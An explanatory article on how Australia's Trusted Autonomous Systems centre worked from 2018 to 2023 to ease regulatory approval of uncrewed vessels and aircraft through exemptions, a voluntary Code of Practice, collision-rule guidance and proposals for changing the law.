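# Trusted Autonomous Systems: assurance, certification and regulation of uncrewed vessels and aircraft in Australia

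## The centre and the rules it faced, 2018 to 2021

Uncrewed vessels do a growing range of work in Australian waters, including mapping the seabed, monitoring reefs, inspecting hulls and hunting for mines. Some uncrewed vessels and aircraft are controlled by a person at a remote console, and others steer themselves within limits that people have set. A safety regulator has to agree before any of them may operate. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) regulates vessels and inherited rules for ships with people on board. The Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) regulates civil aircraft and had written its drone rules for aircraft with a human pilot on the ground. Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS), a defence research centre, spent several years trying to make approval easier to get without lowering safety. It published much more about vessels than about aircraft.

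The Australian government founded TAS in 2018 as the country's first Defence Cooperative Research Centre, a body through which companies, universities and the Department of Defence do research together. The government committed A$50 million over seven years. The first members were BAE Systems Australia, RMIT University, the manufacturer DefendTex and the Department of Defence. Australian Defence Magazine reported that BAE, Thales and Lockheed Martin would lead the opening projects on land, at sea and in the air. Queensland won the headquarters in a competitive process, and Horne (2022) records in *Submission to Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety Legislation* that the state contributed A$15 million.

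Alongside the industry projects, TAS ran two "common good" activities, whose results anyone could use. One dealt with the ethics and law of autonomous systems, the other with what TAS called assurance of autonomy. Rachel Horne, a maritime lawyer, led the second activity and directed its maritime work, while Tom Putland led the work on aircraft. Horne already knew the legislation from working with the federal transport department in 2020 on a reform package that covered how the legislation treated new technology. In the University of York's *Global collaboration to share expertise*, Horne describes the job as working out "why it is hard to use autonomous technology" and then running projects to remove some of the obstacles.

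*Trust & Safety*, a chapter of a national robotics roadmap (Devitt, Horne et al., 2021), defines assurance as providing justified confidence that an increasingly autonomous system will perform reliably and robustly, including operating safely. Certification is a narrower process in which a regulator, or a body it recognises, checks a system against a written standard and issues a document confirming that it complies. Accreditation is the final permission, and an accreditation pathway is the sequence of evidence, checks and approvals that leads to it. An owner with excellent evidence that a system is safe still cannot get it certified if nobody has written a standard that fits, which was roughly the position of owners of uncrewed vessels.

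### What a working vessel needs

The law that applies to a vessel depends on how the vessel is classified. The Marine Safety (Domestic Commercial Vessel) National Law Act 2012 (the National Law) covers any craft that can navigate by water, however it moves. *Uncrewed autonomous marine vessels test the limits of maritime safety frameworks* (Humphries, Horne and colleagues, 2022) explains that an Australian craft in commercial, governmental or research use is a domestic commercial vessel unless another regime applies. The Navigation Act 2012 governs foreign ships and, in general, Australian ships that sail beyond the 200-nautical-mile exclusive economic zone. Defence has its own system for defence vessels, a term whose legal definition later caused problems, and the states regulate recreational boats. Humphries and colleagues knew of no uncrewed vessel that AMSA had authorised under the Navigation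 Act. The civilian ones all operated under the National Law.

The definition of a vessel has no lower limit on size, so it covers even the metre-long submersibles that scientists use as research equipment. AMSA exempted these, but Horne complained that the exemption process took time and money from AMSA and the owners for little gain in safety.

AMSA requires five things of a domestic commercial vessel that has no exemption. Three of them raise obvious difficulties when nobody is aboard.

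| Requirement | What it is | Difficulty for an uncrewed vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Unique vessel identifier | A number displayed on the vessel | None that depends on crew |
| Certificate of survey | Proof that the vessel meets standards for design, construction, stability and safety equipment | Standards include equipment for people on board |
| Certificate of operation | A document describing the operation and the vessels in it | Minimum crewing rules apply |
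| Safety management system | The owner's procedures for running the vessel safely | Usable, but the familiar risks are the wrong ones |
| Certificates of competency | Qualifications of the master and crew | No qualification for remote operation |

An owner normally obtains the identifier and engages an accredited marine surveyor, who is an AMSA-approved inspector. The surveyor examines the vessel and supervises its sea trials, and AMSA can issue the certificate of survey based on this work. The certificate of operation then links the vessel to a particular business and its crewing. Skipping a step is an offence. The National Law in force in November 2018 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2018) has separate offences for the owner and master of a vessel that operates without a certificate of survey.

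Much of the difficulty over people on board comes from the National Law's definition of "crew" as individuals who work on board the vessel. The law defines the "master" as the person who has command or charge of the vessel, without specifying where that person must be, so on the wording alone a master could be on shore. AMSA read the crewing rules differently. According to Horne, even for a vessel under 12 metres, where the minimum crew is one, AMSA would not count a master supervising remotely as that crew member. AMSA's marine orders, the detailed rules its chief executive makes under the Act, also did not let certificate holders perform their duties from shore, and they set no qualification for remote operators.

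Survey raised a different problem. The technical standard behind it, the National Standard for Commercial Vessels, was written for conventional boats, and some of its content makes no sense on an uncrewed vessel. Humphries and colleagues mention life rafts, life jackets, drinking water and fire extinguishers that somebody has to pick up and use. Owners had to account for this equipment even though nobody would use it. A regulator can easily remove such requirements, but it was harder to fill the gap on steering software, which no standard covered. The National Standard had no provisions on algorithms, software or data, as Horne pointed out in the 2022 submission, and marine surveyors generally had no training in checking them.

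### Running on exemptions

The Act itself requires the certificates, so AMSA could not fix this by rewriting its marine orders and could only grant exemptions. A general exemption covers a class of vessels, people or operations that meet stated conditions. Some take effect automatically and others need an application. Three mattered most to uncrewed vessels. The first exempts certain categories of vessel from the certificate of survey. The second does the same for the certificate of operation, including for vessels under 7.5 metres in sheltered waters that carry no passengers or dangerous cargo. The third allows temporary operations, such as trials, without either certificate.

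Everything else needed a specific exemption, which AMSA grants to one applicant under section 143 of the National Law. According to AMSA's application form, the applicant must have "extraordinary reasons" for not complying, and the exemption must not jeopardise the safety of vessels or people. The other route was what AMSA calls an equivalent means of compliance, in which an owner proposes a different technical solution and shows that it works at least as well as the standard one. This test is easier because it requires no extraordinary reasons, but AMSA's *Autonomous vessels in Australia* rules it out for crewing requirements, which an uncrewed vessel cannot meet.

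Exemptions, though meant for extraordinary cases, thus became the usual way to get permission to operate an autonomous vessel. *Analysis of the current regulatory landscape for autonomous and remotely operated vessels* (Horne, Grimley and colleagues, 2024) reported that every autonomous vessel in Australia to date had relied on them. AMSA described exemptions as suitable for the "formative stages" of regulating these vessels and said it was working on something more sustainable.

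Part of the delay came from a lack of understanding on both sides, which a better exemption form would not have fixed. Devitt and colleagues describe operators who did not understand the regulatory framework and had no record of safe operation, and a regulator that did not understand the technology. The problem was worse when an operator proposed an AI system to address a risk without explaining how it worked or providing evidence that it did.

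### AMSA's approach, 2018 to 2020

AMSA was itself new to much of this work, having begun providing services directly to domestic commercial vessels only in July 2018. That November, it undertook its first large exercise in exempting uncrewed vessels at Autonomous Warrior 2018, a Defence-led event in which commercial vessels also took part. AMSA's rules applied to many of them, and it used specific exemptions to let them operate. Lemon (2019), then AMSA's manager of systems safety, presented the event in *Marine Autonomous Systems*, a set of conference slides, as a way to test the regulator's approach and build up precedents. The slides also include tentative policy ideas, such as sorting vessels by weight and speed, with kinetic energy as a measure of risk, and requiring surveys that the regulator would not necessarily carry out itself. Lemon also warned developers that a "hobbyist mentality"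 would not produce enough rigour.

In September 2019 AMSA and TAS hosted a two-day Autonomous Vessel Forum in Canberra for 135 experts from industry, universities and government. AMSA's *Australian Autonomous Vessel Forum, 19-20 September 2019 Post-event Communique* (2019) lists nine themes, two of which had consequences. Participants wanted assurance to apply to a system's behaviour and functions rather than to a specific technology, and they wanted regulators to allow for testing and for the "safe failure of both technology and regulation". They also agreed that Australian and international law did not recognise autonomous operation, but that the flexibility already in the rules was often underused. This view is compatible with TAS's later case for changing the Act, because an operator can make better use of exemptions while still wanting to stop needing them. Groves, speaking for AMSA,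 resisted the idea that the country needed more regulation, and told the shipping paper DCN that it needed legislation that "facilitates and doesn't get in the way".

A formal policy followed on 20 February 2020. In it, AMSA (2020) requires uncrewed and autonomous vessels to be as safe as conventionally crewed ones. AMSA assesses them by the risk of the operation and promises light-touch regulation where that risk is suitably low. It also promises to use third parties' expertise and publish flexible guidance. The policy sets no measure for "as safe as", so whoever assessed each application had to judge whether a vessel met that standard.

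AMSA's guidance for small vessels applies to uncrewed vessels under 12 metres that travel at no more than 10 knots. These limits fit Lemon's kinetic-energy idea reasonably well. The vessels must stay within operational areas C, D and E. Area C is the restricted offshore zone, roughly the first 30 nautical miles from the coast, and D and E are partially smooth and smooth waters. The vessels may not carry people or dangerous goods, and AMSA generally expects a rescue vessel to be able to assist, recover or report on them within six hours. Vessels that are longer or go farther out normally have to go through the full survey system.

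A vessel inside those limits still needs a specific exemption from survey. The guidance tells the owner what to put in the application, and it mixes ordinary seaworthiness with new demands:

- The hull must stay afloat even if its largest single compartment is damaged.
- A competent person must be responsible for control whenever the vessel operates, with enough information to spot hazards and to follow the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.
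- The vessel must be able to inform others of its position, size, course and status.
- The owner must supply an operating manual, a maintenance manual and a failure mode and effects analysis.

The failure analysis is the part that comes closest to examining autonomy. An engineer asks how each system the automation affects could fail, traces what the vessel would then do, and sets out a control. AMSA prefers engineered controls to operational ones, so it would prefer a fuel valve that closes automatically when something fails to an instruction for someone to close it.

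In area C, the inspector should be an accredited marine surveyor or a recognised organisation, which is a body AMSA lists for such work. In areas D and E, AMSA may accept a competent person, defined as someone with suitable training, qualifications or experience. The inspector verifies the failure analysis and the manuals and tests the vessel, but may rely instead on outside documents. AMSA's examples include expert reports from the designers and manufacturers of the automation. This concession is sensible because few surveyors could read the code, but it means the evidence on the software could come mainly from the people who wrote it.

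### Two robots on the Great Barrier Reef

The clearest examples of how this worked for an applicant are two small submersibles. RangerBot, from the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), is 75 centimetres long, weighs 16 kilograms and travels at about one knot. CoralAUV, a joint project of QUT and the Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS), is 1.2 metres long and weighs 35 kilograms. Humphries and colleagues, two of whom had led the approval work for the institutions, describe the process for both from the applicants' side.

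QUT and AIMS faced the same rules but received different permits and advice from AMSA. QUT received a temporary permit for RangerBot from September to December 2020, then a second one to March 2021, after which AMSA advised it to seek a five-year specific exemption. AIMS received one permit for RangerBot in mid-2020 and another for CoralAUV from February to May 2021. AMSA then advised AIMS to apply for a two-year exemption so that it could keep testing and build a case for regular use. Differences in the robots' software explain some of this. The robots were similar in size, but CoralAUV could follow the contour of a reef by itself, while RangerBot ran simpler missions. Even so, neither institution could have predicted this sequence of permits and advice from what AMSA had published.

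The permits were also too short. They lasted about 90 days, but a single round of testing, from mobilising a team to acting on what it learned, can take three months. Humphries and colleagues put a realistic development cycle at two years. Some conditions, such as a radio announcement every few minutes that autonomous systems were operating, suited only a brief trial. AMSA calls for "sufficient" testing or evidence in parts of its guidance, but the applicants found no public explanation of how much was enough for a safety case, which is the argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

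AIMS had dealt with a commercial device that had a software bug. If an operator ran a certain mission configuration at a certain time, the device would set off for its home waypoint, which was in China. AIMS had no access to the control logic and could not have foreseen this, and a surveyor inspecting the hull would not have found the bug.

Yet AIMS and QUT did get both robots into the water under the exemptions. They had to argue from the actual hazards, including lithium batteries and the effect on other reef users, and QUT could point to RangerBot's low kinetic energy. Humphries and colleagues suggest that such an assessment from first principles is arguably safer than certifying a robot against rules for crewed boats. They object to the burden of repeating it for every vessel as the number of applicants grows, with assessors whose understanding of autonomy varied. That seems a fair reading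 of the evidence, but two small, slow submersibles are an easy case for safety and provide little evidence about a 12-metre surface vessel in a shipping lane.

### Aircraft, and the problem of updates

Uncrewed aircraft had more settled rules than uncrewed vessels. Devitt and colleagues judged air "arguably" the most developed domain for regulating robots, with CASA already dealing with a growing variety of flying machines, and public roads the least developed. Part 101 of the Civil Aviation Safety Regulations covers uncrewed aircraft and rockets. It sorts remotely piloted aircraft by weight, with dividing lines at 2, 25 and 150 kilograms among others. An operator who wants to go beyond the standard operating conditions has to show that the flight poses no adverse risk to aviation safety. For that CASA had adopted an international method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, in which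 the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft determines how much the operator must prove.

The lead was more in remote piloting than in autonomy. Regulation 101.097 forbids anyone to release an autonomous aircraft without CASA's approval, but CASA had not specified what requirements such an aircraft must meet. In practice it applied the requirements for remotely piloted aircraft to everything from hobbyists' drones to autonomous aircraft. Devitt and colleagues expected this to become a problem, because an aircraft with no human in control needs different communications and presents different risks. Most drones also flew in low airspace away from airliners, so the harder task of having both share airspace had yet to be done.

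Software updates made both uncrewed aircraft and vessels difficult to certify. Traditional certification assumes that a product will stay as it was when inspected. An inspector examines it before sale or first use, and the regulator issues a certificate. But a user can install a software update in minutes and change how the machine behaves, so the certificate then describes an earlier version. The regulator could certify the machine again after each update, but certification takes substantial time and updates come often, so the next version may arrive before the last one is certified. Systems that keep learning in service are even harder to certify, because their behaviour can drift without an update.

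Devitt and colleagues concluded that one-off assurance before deployment would no longer be viable, and that regulators would probably have to automate the checking. They proposed "assurance as a service", in which a program constantly queries a robot as it works and compares its answers with the rules it should follow. The proposal had not been trialled, and they acknowledged that it needs a communications link, which military operations and undersea mining may not have. This is a major limitation for vessels, because a submerged robot such as CoralAUV cannot answer a constant stream of radio queries. It would have to carry its own monitor, which would also need assurance.

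## Codes, guidance and test standards, 2021 to 2022

Assurance as a service was only a proposal, and owners still had to work out which standards suited their vessel each time they sought an exemption. Horne (2022), in *Submission in response to the Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety Legislation*, describes vessels that generally complied with a "pastiche of standards". Owners could soon have to repeat this work, because a new version might replace a platform after only six months. In 2021 TAS began writing the missing documents.

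### The Pathfinder project

It did so through the National Accreditation Support Facility Pathfinder project. Unmanned Airspace's *Queensland, Australia, launches new detect and avoid research project led by Revolution Aerospace* lists the project's aims. TAS wanted to make it easier to design, build, test, accredit and operate an autonomous system in Australia without compromising safety. It also wanted to promote Queensland's test ranges and persuade Australian and foreign companies to base their testing in the state. It would also investigate, design and help to create an independent body that could continue the work and link industry, operators and regulators.

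The interest in Queensland reflects the state's funding. Queensland has ReefWorks, a tropical marine test range that AIMS runs in Townsville, and the Queensland Flight Test Range in Cloncurry, which was then Australia's only commercial flight test range. But a company that books a range still needs permission to operate there. AIMS recorded that a TAS showcase at ReefWorks in September 2022, where several operators demonstrated their vessels, needed approval from both AMSA and the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority. The state hoped to attract testing business, so it had good reason to pay for clearer approval processes.

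TAS, a research centre, had reasons to write a safety code even though Australia already had a safety regulator, AMSA. AMSA had invited help by promising in its 2020 policy to draw on outside expertise. TAS also had an interest of its own, since it was funding defence projects that would need approval. The trade publication Defence Connect reported that a lack of established, suitable accreditation requirements had been a challenge for the centre. Horne pointed to a precedent in Australia's heavy vehicle law, under which industry organisations write codes of practice with government grants, and argued that AMSA should build on existing codes instead of starting from scratch.

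An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that an organisation set up to get autonomous systems into use was writing the benchmark for their safety. AMSA kept the power to refuse an application, however, so the Code could influence its decisions but not replace them.

### The Code of Practice

TAS announced plans for a code in June 2021. According to Spatial Source's *Code of practice for autonomous vehicles* (2021), it would start by reviewing similar codes, including one from Britain and one from Lloyd's Register, a classification society (a private body that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them). The British code gives practical guidance on designing, building and safely operating autonomous and semi-autonomous vessels under 24 metres. An industry working group prepared it and the British regulator, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, reviewed it, according to Maritime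 UK's *Being a responsible industry*. TAS planned a similar process, in which it would write the code itself and consult the regulator.

TAS planned to consult AMSA, the maritime working group of the Australian Association for Unmanned Systems and two organisations of marine surveyors, because surveyors would have to inspect vessels against the code. TAS expected to have a draft by October 2021 and to release one for public consultation before the end of the year. It published Edition 1 of the *Australian Code of Practice* in April 2022, with standards for designing, building, surveying and operating autonomous and remotely operated vessels. The original plan also covered airborne drones, but the published Code covers only vessels.

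The fullest account of the Code from a user's perspective is *A Case Study in the Application of Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS) Australian Code* (Stotz, Catton and Cameron, 2024), by three engineers at the ship design firm Gibbs & Cox Australia. It describes the Code as applying to autonomous surface vessels less than 12 metres long with an operational speed of no more than 10 knots. AMSA's guidance for small vessels sets the same limits. The Code therefore gave most help to owners who already had some guidance, and less to anyone building a larger or faster vessel, which could do more damage in a collision.

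The Code is voluntary. In a later notice to users, Trusted Autonomous Systems describes it as a reference point for best practice and a standard against which owners can demonstrate compliance when applying to AMSA. Owners who did not follow the Code had to convince AMSA in some other way that their vessel was safe. All owners still needed AMSA's permission, usually an exemption, even if they met every part of the Code.

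Horne wanted codes of practice to do more than this. The National Law places general safety duties on owners, masters and others, and Horne said a code gave them "one voluntary means" of meeting such a duty, so an owner could follow the code or find another way to be equally safe. Horne added that many people developing autonomous systems poorly understood their general duties, and that AMSA would have to explain a code's legal effect clearly. Otherwise, an owner might treat a voluntary code as compulsory, or assume that following it guaranteed approval.

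### The seven steps

Stotz and colleagues list seven steps for complying with the Code. The owner begins with a concept of operations, which describes what the vessel will do, where, and who will control it. This comes first because the risk depends so much on the use, and a vessel that is harmless in a closed bay may be dangerous in a shipping channel.

Next, the owner assesses the risks in the system's design. The Code calls for a recognised method and refers to the Formal Safety Assessment of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. An assessor using that method identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each, lists ways of controlling it and compares their costs and benefits. The IMO developed the method to write rules that apply to many ships, so the owner of one small vessel would have to scale it down considerably.

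The third step is to write and implement a safety management system. Every domestic commercial vessel needs one, but for an uncrewed vessel it is also a convenient place to keep the evidence. The recommended contents include the concept of operations, operating procedures, risk assessment and emergency plan.

The owner then assesses what crew the vessel needs, following Marine Order 504, which contains AMSA's detailed rules on operating vessels. This is the weakest step. Horne, TAS's head of assurance, had complained in March 2022 that the factors an owner must consider assume that people will be on the vessel, which makes the assessment unhelpful for an autonomous one. TAS could not change a marine order, so it could only refer owners to the existing assessment.

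The owner then makes sure the vessel complies with the COLREGs rules that apply to it, and fills in a design record, a template TAS supplied to help with this check. The seventh step is to comply with the relevant chapters of the Code.

An owner who completes the seven steps has a set of documents that AMSA can compare with those of other applicants. This partly addresses the complaint from QUT and AIMS that they had to build their arguments from first principles. It does less to address their other complaint, that they did not know how much testing was enough, because the steps specify which documents to prepare but not how much testing to do.

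### The kinetic-energy test

The owner also has to find out whether the vessel needs a certificate of survey or whether they can seek an exemption. The Code provides a matrix for this based on kinetic energy, the measure of risk that Lemon had suggested for AMSA. Kinetic energy is half the vessel's mass multiplied by the square of its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. It is easy to calculate and a reasonable guide to how much damage a collision could do. It does not measure how likely a collision is, which depends on the traffic and on how well the vessel steers.

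Stotz and colleagues put the limit for a survey-exempt vessel at 100,000 "KJ", which would normally mean kilojoules, but their own arithmetic does not fit that unit. They apply the test to EMAPS, a vessel their firm was building, which weighs 1,200 kilograms fully loaded. They get 60,000 at 10 knots because they put the speed into the formula in knots. With the speed in metres per second, which the formula needs to give joules, the energy is about 15,900 joules, or 16 kilojoules. At the vessel's top speed of 17 knots, the calculation in knots gives 173,400, which is over the limit, while the correct figure is about 45,900 joules.

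The choice of unit makes a large difference to which vessels pass:

| Unit of the 100,000 limit | Heaviest vessel that passes at 10 knots | EMAPS at 17 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Half of kilograms × knots squared | 2 tonnes | Fails |
| Joules | About 7.6 tonnes | Passes |
| Kilojoules | About 7,600 tonnes | Passes |

TAS cannot have intended kilojoules, because a limit that allows a 7,600-tonne ship would be useless for vessels under 12 metres. The other two units are both plausible, and the worked figures from Stotz and colleagues do not show which is right. The result also depends on the speed the owner enters. If the calculation uses knots, EMAPS fails at its top speed but passes at 10 knots, so it matters whether the owner is allowed to commit to a lower speed. These uncertainties would matter a great deal to the owner of a three-tonne survey boat, but not to the owner of a robot like RangerBot,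 which has about two joules of energy at its usual speed.

### Worked examples and the collision rules

TAS published guidance materials alongside the Code to help owners apply it and get through AMSA's processes. The materials include examples of compliance for two WAM-Vs, which are small uncrewed catamarans, one 5 metres long and the other 6 metres. These show owners what a satisfactory answer looks like, which is hard to learn from a list of requirements. The examples are most useful to owners of similar vessels and less useful to owners of submersibles.

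Stotz and colleagues note that the TAS documents discuss AMSA's exemptions in depth but do not mention its Generic Equivalent Solutions, which are ready-made alternatives to parts of the standard for domestic commercial vessels. AMSA did not write these solutions for autonomous vessels, but Stotz and colleagues found them directly relevant to some of the problems such vessels raise. The omission is surprising because an owner who uses an accepted equivalent has one less exemption to justify.

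The collision rules, known as the COLREGs, needed a separate tool. They cover matters such as keeping a lookout, choosing a safe speed and giving way, and they apply whether or not anyone is aboard. However, Horne explained in an AIMS media release (2022) that they assume a vessel has people on board who can perceive their surroundings and make decisions. Rule 5, for instance, requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other available means. An uncrewed vessel may have cameras, radar and a microphone, with a remote operator watching a screen. The rule does not specify whether that counts as sight and hearing, or how good the picture has to be.

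TAS developed the COLREGs Operator Guidance Framework with Frazer-Nash Consultancy, an engineering firm, after consulting AMSA, operators and others in the industry. It is available as an annex to the Code and as an online tool. The user finds out which rules apply to a particular vessel and operation, then what the vessel must be able to do to comply, and then how to demonstrate that it can. For the lookout rule, this replaces argument about the meaning of "sight" with the more practical question of what the sensors and the operator can detect. However, the framework's interpretation of the rules is not binding, and a court considering a collision could take a different view of what a proper lookout requires.

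Operators put the framework into practice at the ReefWorks showcase in September 2022. BTB Marine, James Cook University, Unique Group and AIMS took part, and TAS held a two-day forum on regulation alongside the showcase. A planned demonstration with regulators watching is an easy test of collision avoidance, but it let AMSA's staff see how operators were interpreting the rules.

### The RAS-Gateway

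By 2022 an owner might need the Code, the guidance materials, the COLREGs framework and several AMSA documents, and first had to know that they existed. TAS brought much of this material together on a website, the Robotics and Autonomous Systems Gateway (RAS-Gateway), which it built with the Brisbane digital consultancy Aginic. Queensland funded both the website and the Code.

Advance Queensland, the state's innovation programme, lists the site's main features. The Maritime Regulatory Pathway Finder helps users identify the requirements and processes that apply to their vessel, which is useful because a vessel can fall into many legal categories. The site also has a library of resources, information about the ranges at Townsville and Cloncurry, and the online version of the COLREGs framework. For aircraft, a Specific Operations Exploration Tool helps operators assess the risks on the ground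 and in the air, as CASA's assessment method requires.

The website could save owners a lot of searching and some of the cost of professional advice. It could shorten AMSA's own assessment only by leading to better applications. TAS later surveyed users to find out whether the site and the Code were helping.

In March 2022 Horne also listed three wider plans for TAS. The first was a safety assurance framework for autonomous systems. The second was a feasibility study for ASSURED-M, a platform that would help operators identify and carry out the assurance their vessels needed. The study would also explore whether simulation could provide some of the evidence. The third was Trusted Autonomous Systems Advisory, a business unit that would sell or otherwise provide regulatory support to commercial and defence clients. It resembled the independent body that the Pathfinder project was supposed to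 help create, but it would have been part of TAS. Horne's November 2022 list of the centre's completed tools for vessels contained the Code, the guidance materials, the COLREGs framework and the RAS-Gateway, but none of these three.

### Help from York

The completed tools dealt mainly with what an owner had to show and to whom. They were less useful to an engineer working out how to establish that a machine-learning system was safe. Horne told the University of York that TAS had no projects looking at "how to actually do assurance", and certainly none as detailed as York's own work.

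York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme had developed a method, AMLAS, for assuring machine-learning components. The developer sets safety requirements for the component, gathers evidence on the training data, the trained model and its performance in use, and assembles it into a safety case. Jason Scholz, then chief executive of TAS, encouraged a collaboration, which Horne set up. The York team gave three public webinars for the Australians on AMLAS and the ethics of assuring AI, and Horne visited York in 2022.

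York's technical guidance complemented TAS's general guidance. An Australian owner could in principle use AMLAS to produce evidence about a vessel's software and include it in the documents the Code required. But three webinars could not train many surveyors, and Horne named short courses for operators as a subject for future collaboration.

### A detect-and-avoid standard for aircraft

TAS's main project on standards for aircraft dealt with much the same problem as the COLREGs framework. Regulations 163 and 163A of Australia's Civil Aviation Regulations 1988 required pilots to watch for other aircraft and avoid them. TAS regarded these "see and avoid" requirements as the largest obstacle to bringing uncrewed aircraft into shared airspace. The obstacle was the same whether a remote pilot or a computer was flying, and it was most serious when the aircraft flew beyond visual line of sight,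 too far away for the pilot on the ground to see it and the air around it.

Operators could get round this by contacting other airspace users and agreeing how to stay apart. According to Unmanned Airspace, TAS considered this too labour-intensive for the number of flights it expected. The alternative was a detect-and-avoid system, which uses sensors to detect other aircraft and keep clear of them. But it was unclear how an operator could prove to CASA that such a system could adequately replace a pilot's eyes.

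TAS engaged Revolution Aerospace to lead the development of a design, test and evaluation standard for low-risk, uncontrolled airspace away from airports, where air traffic controllers do not keep aircraft apart. This was a sensible place to start because there are fewer aircraft to collide with and many Australian drone operations take place there. The standard left the busier airspace around airports for later.

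Under the standard, an applicant would first derive high-level safety objectives for the operation, then use them to develop requirements for verification (checking that the system meets its specification) and validation (checking that the specification suits the job). Simulations and tests would then show whether the system met the objectives. Finally, the applicant would package the results and a record of the process for the regulator. The launch announcement contained no pass marks, such as the distance at which a system must detect a light aircraft or the proportion of aircraft it may miss. Those numbers are the hardest part of such a standard to agree on, and they largely determine how safe the approved systems will be.

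CASA's role was to advise during the drafting and decide on applications afterwards. TAS wanted a process CASA would accept, and planned to consult both CASA and the Australian Association for Unmanned Systems. TAS hoped to have the process ready for testing by the end of the year in which the project began. Industry partners would then apply the standard to real systems at the Queensland Flight Test Range in a second project.

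It is unclear whether Revolution Aerospace finished the standard or whether CASA accepted it. Acceptance mattered more for this standard than for the Code of Practice, which a vessel owner could use as a checklist even without AMSA's approval. An aircraft operator who paid for simulations and flight tests under a standard that CASA had not accepted might have to repeat them.

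## The case for changing the law, 2021 to 2023

The Code of Practice and the other tools could help owners apply for exemptions, but only Parliament could remove the need for exemptions. In December 2021 the Australian government commissioned an independent review of the law on domestic commercial vessels, which gave TAS a chance to ask for changes. A three-person panel had to decide whether the law suited a fleet of about 32,000 vessels. TAS represented a tiny part of that fleet, as Humphries and colleagues knew of at least a dozen market-ready uncrewed vessels in civilian use.

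Horne, Putland and Brady made the general argument for reform in *Regulating trusted autonomous systems in Australia*. A regulator can cope with a few novel machines by exempting each one, but the work grows with the number of applicants. Australia's safety regulators were willing to help but short of resources, so new rules came slowly. Horne, Putland and Brady therefore wanted third parties to write and test new frameworks. TAS was such a third party, so they were also arguing for its work. Their reasoning applies to aircraft too, but TAS's detailed proposals for legal change concerned vessels.

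### Defects and remedies

In March 2022 Horne told the panel that the National Law had four defects. One was that it regulates vessels, operators and crews, while the new risks come from algorithms, software and data. Horne asked the panel to consider a separate legal framework for autonomous systems, possibly with its own regulator.

The law was also inflexible. Horne proposed that marine orders should determine which vessels need certificates, which standards apply and how owners can show that they comply. AMSA could then adjust the requirements without waiting for Parliament. The Act required a certificate for every vessel that had no exemption, but under Horne's proposal a vessel would need one only if the orders required it for that class. Horne also wanted AMSA to be able to accredit a wider range of people as surveyors, because few existing surveyors could assess software.

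Flexibility alone would leave owners unsure what to expect, because AMSA could use the same power to impose heavy or light requirements and could change them more often. Horne recognised this in a second submission in November 2022, which asked AMSA to publish a timetable and a framework setting out when it would require certification and what vessels that did not need it would have to do instead.

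The third defect was in the definitions. Horne wanted "crew" and "master" to allow for people who operate or supervise vessels remotely, including one person supervising several vessels. Horne also suggested narrowing the definition of a vessel, which covered metre-long submersibles, or using regulations to exclude very small craft. A more limited option was to exclude very small craft used for scientific research, perhaps only at certain institutions. That would have helped AIMS and QUT, but could have left out companies using the same 16-kilogram robot for the same job at no greater risk.

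### Vessels on their way to the navy

The fourth defect affected TAS's own defence projects. A vessel that Defence paid for and intended to use could still count as a domestic commercial vessel while a company built and tested it.

To count as a defence vessel, and so fall outside the National Law, a vessel must normally meet four conditions at once:

- The Australian Defence Force or a foreign military operates it for naval or military purposes.
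- A member of that force commands it.
- It bears external marks of nationality.
- Seafarers under armed forces discipline man it.

A government vessel also qualifies if its only use is non-commercial government service as a naval auxiliary.

For example, a company building a mine-hunting boat for the navy might test it in a bay with civilian engineers operating it, no naval officer in command and no naval markings. The boat would not meet the definition of a defence vessel, so the company would have to satisfy AMSA, even though the boat will leave AMSA's system once the navy takes over. The law treats an unfinished vessel as a domestic commercial vessel if it will be one on completion, but the definition of a defence vessel has no matching clause. Even after delivery, the boat might not meet the fourth condition, because it is unclear how seafarers can "man" a vessel with nobody aboard.

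Horne suggested widening the exclusion to cover vessels that companies build for Defence to use, and vessels operating on Defence's instructions or for its purposes. The existing definition follows that of a warship in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, so Horne advised the panel to get legal advice before changing it. By November Horne was arguing more forcefully that the rules were slowing the development of defence technology and that this had implications for national security.

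The case for some change is strong, since it makes little sense for a prototype to have to meet one regulator's requirements when it will move to another regulator on delivery. However, intention is a loose test, because a company with a prototype and no buyer could say that it hoped to sell to the navy. Other people using the bay would also face the same risk of collision whichever agency supervised the boat, so a wider exclusion would protect them only if Defence checked contractors' trials as carefully as AMSA did.

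### Sandboxes, trusted partners and a separate regulator

The panel published a draft report in August 2022. Horne supported its recommendations on new technology in principle but thought they would take years to implement, because many other issues were ahead of autonomous vessels. The November submission therefore asked for measures that AMSA could introduce sooner, mostly through exemptions and policy.

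The draft had proposed an AMSA taskforce on emerging technology, and Horne wanted it to have the power to set up regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a regulator relaxes some rules within limits so that people can test new technology and the regulator can improve the rules. Horne did not specify how large a vessel could take part, where it could go or how long a trial could last, although those limits would determine whether a sandbox was safe.

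A related proposal was a national framework for testing, which AMSA could establish through a general exemption. Defence companies could then test their vessels against suitable standards without each applying separately. But the states and territories would still control matters such as waterways and environmental management, and Horne acknowledged that they could continue to limit or prevent trials in their own waters.

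Horne also wanted AMSA to issue general exemptions quickly to "trusted partners", meaning organisations with a record of rigorous safety and risk management. Horne's examples were Defence and federal bodies such as AIMS. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority had set a partial precedent. While AMSA was giving RangerBot permits for about three months at a time, the authority gave QUT a permit that lasted until 2024. It later allowed AIMS to use CoralAUV routinely under a general permit that ran from 2021 to 2027. But the authority was mainly concerned with harm to the reef, so its long permits do not prove that AMSA could safely do the same.

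The idea of a separate regulator came from plans for self-driving cars. Australia's transport ministers had agreed to create a national regulator to oversee the companies responsible for automated driving systems, and an Automated Vehicle Safety Law, which Horne expected to take effect in 2026. Before first supplying a system, a company would certify it against set safety criteria and submit a statement of compliance for approval. The company would then have to make sure the system continued to comply.

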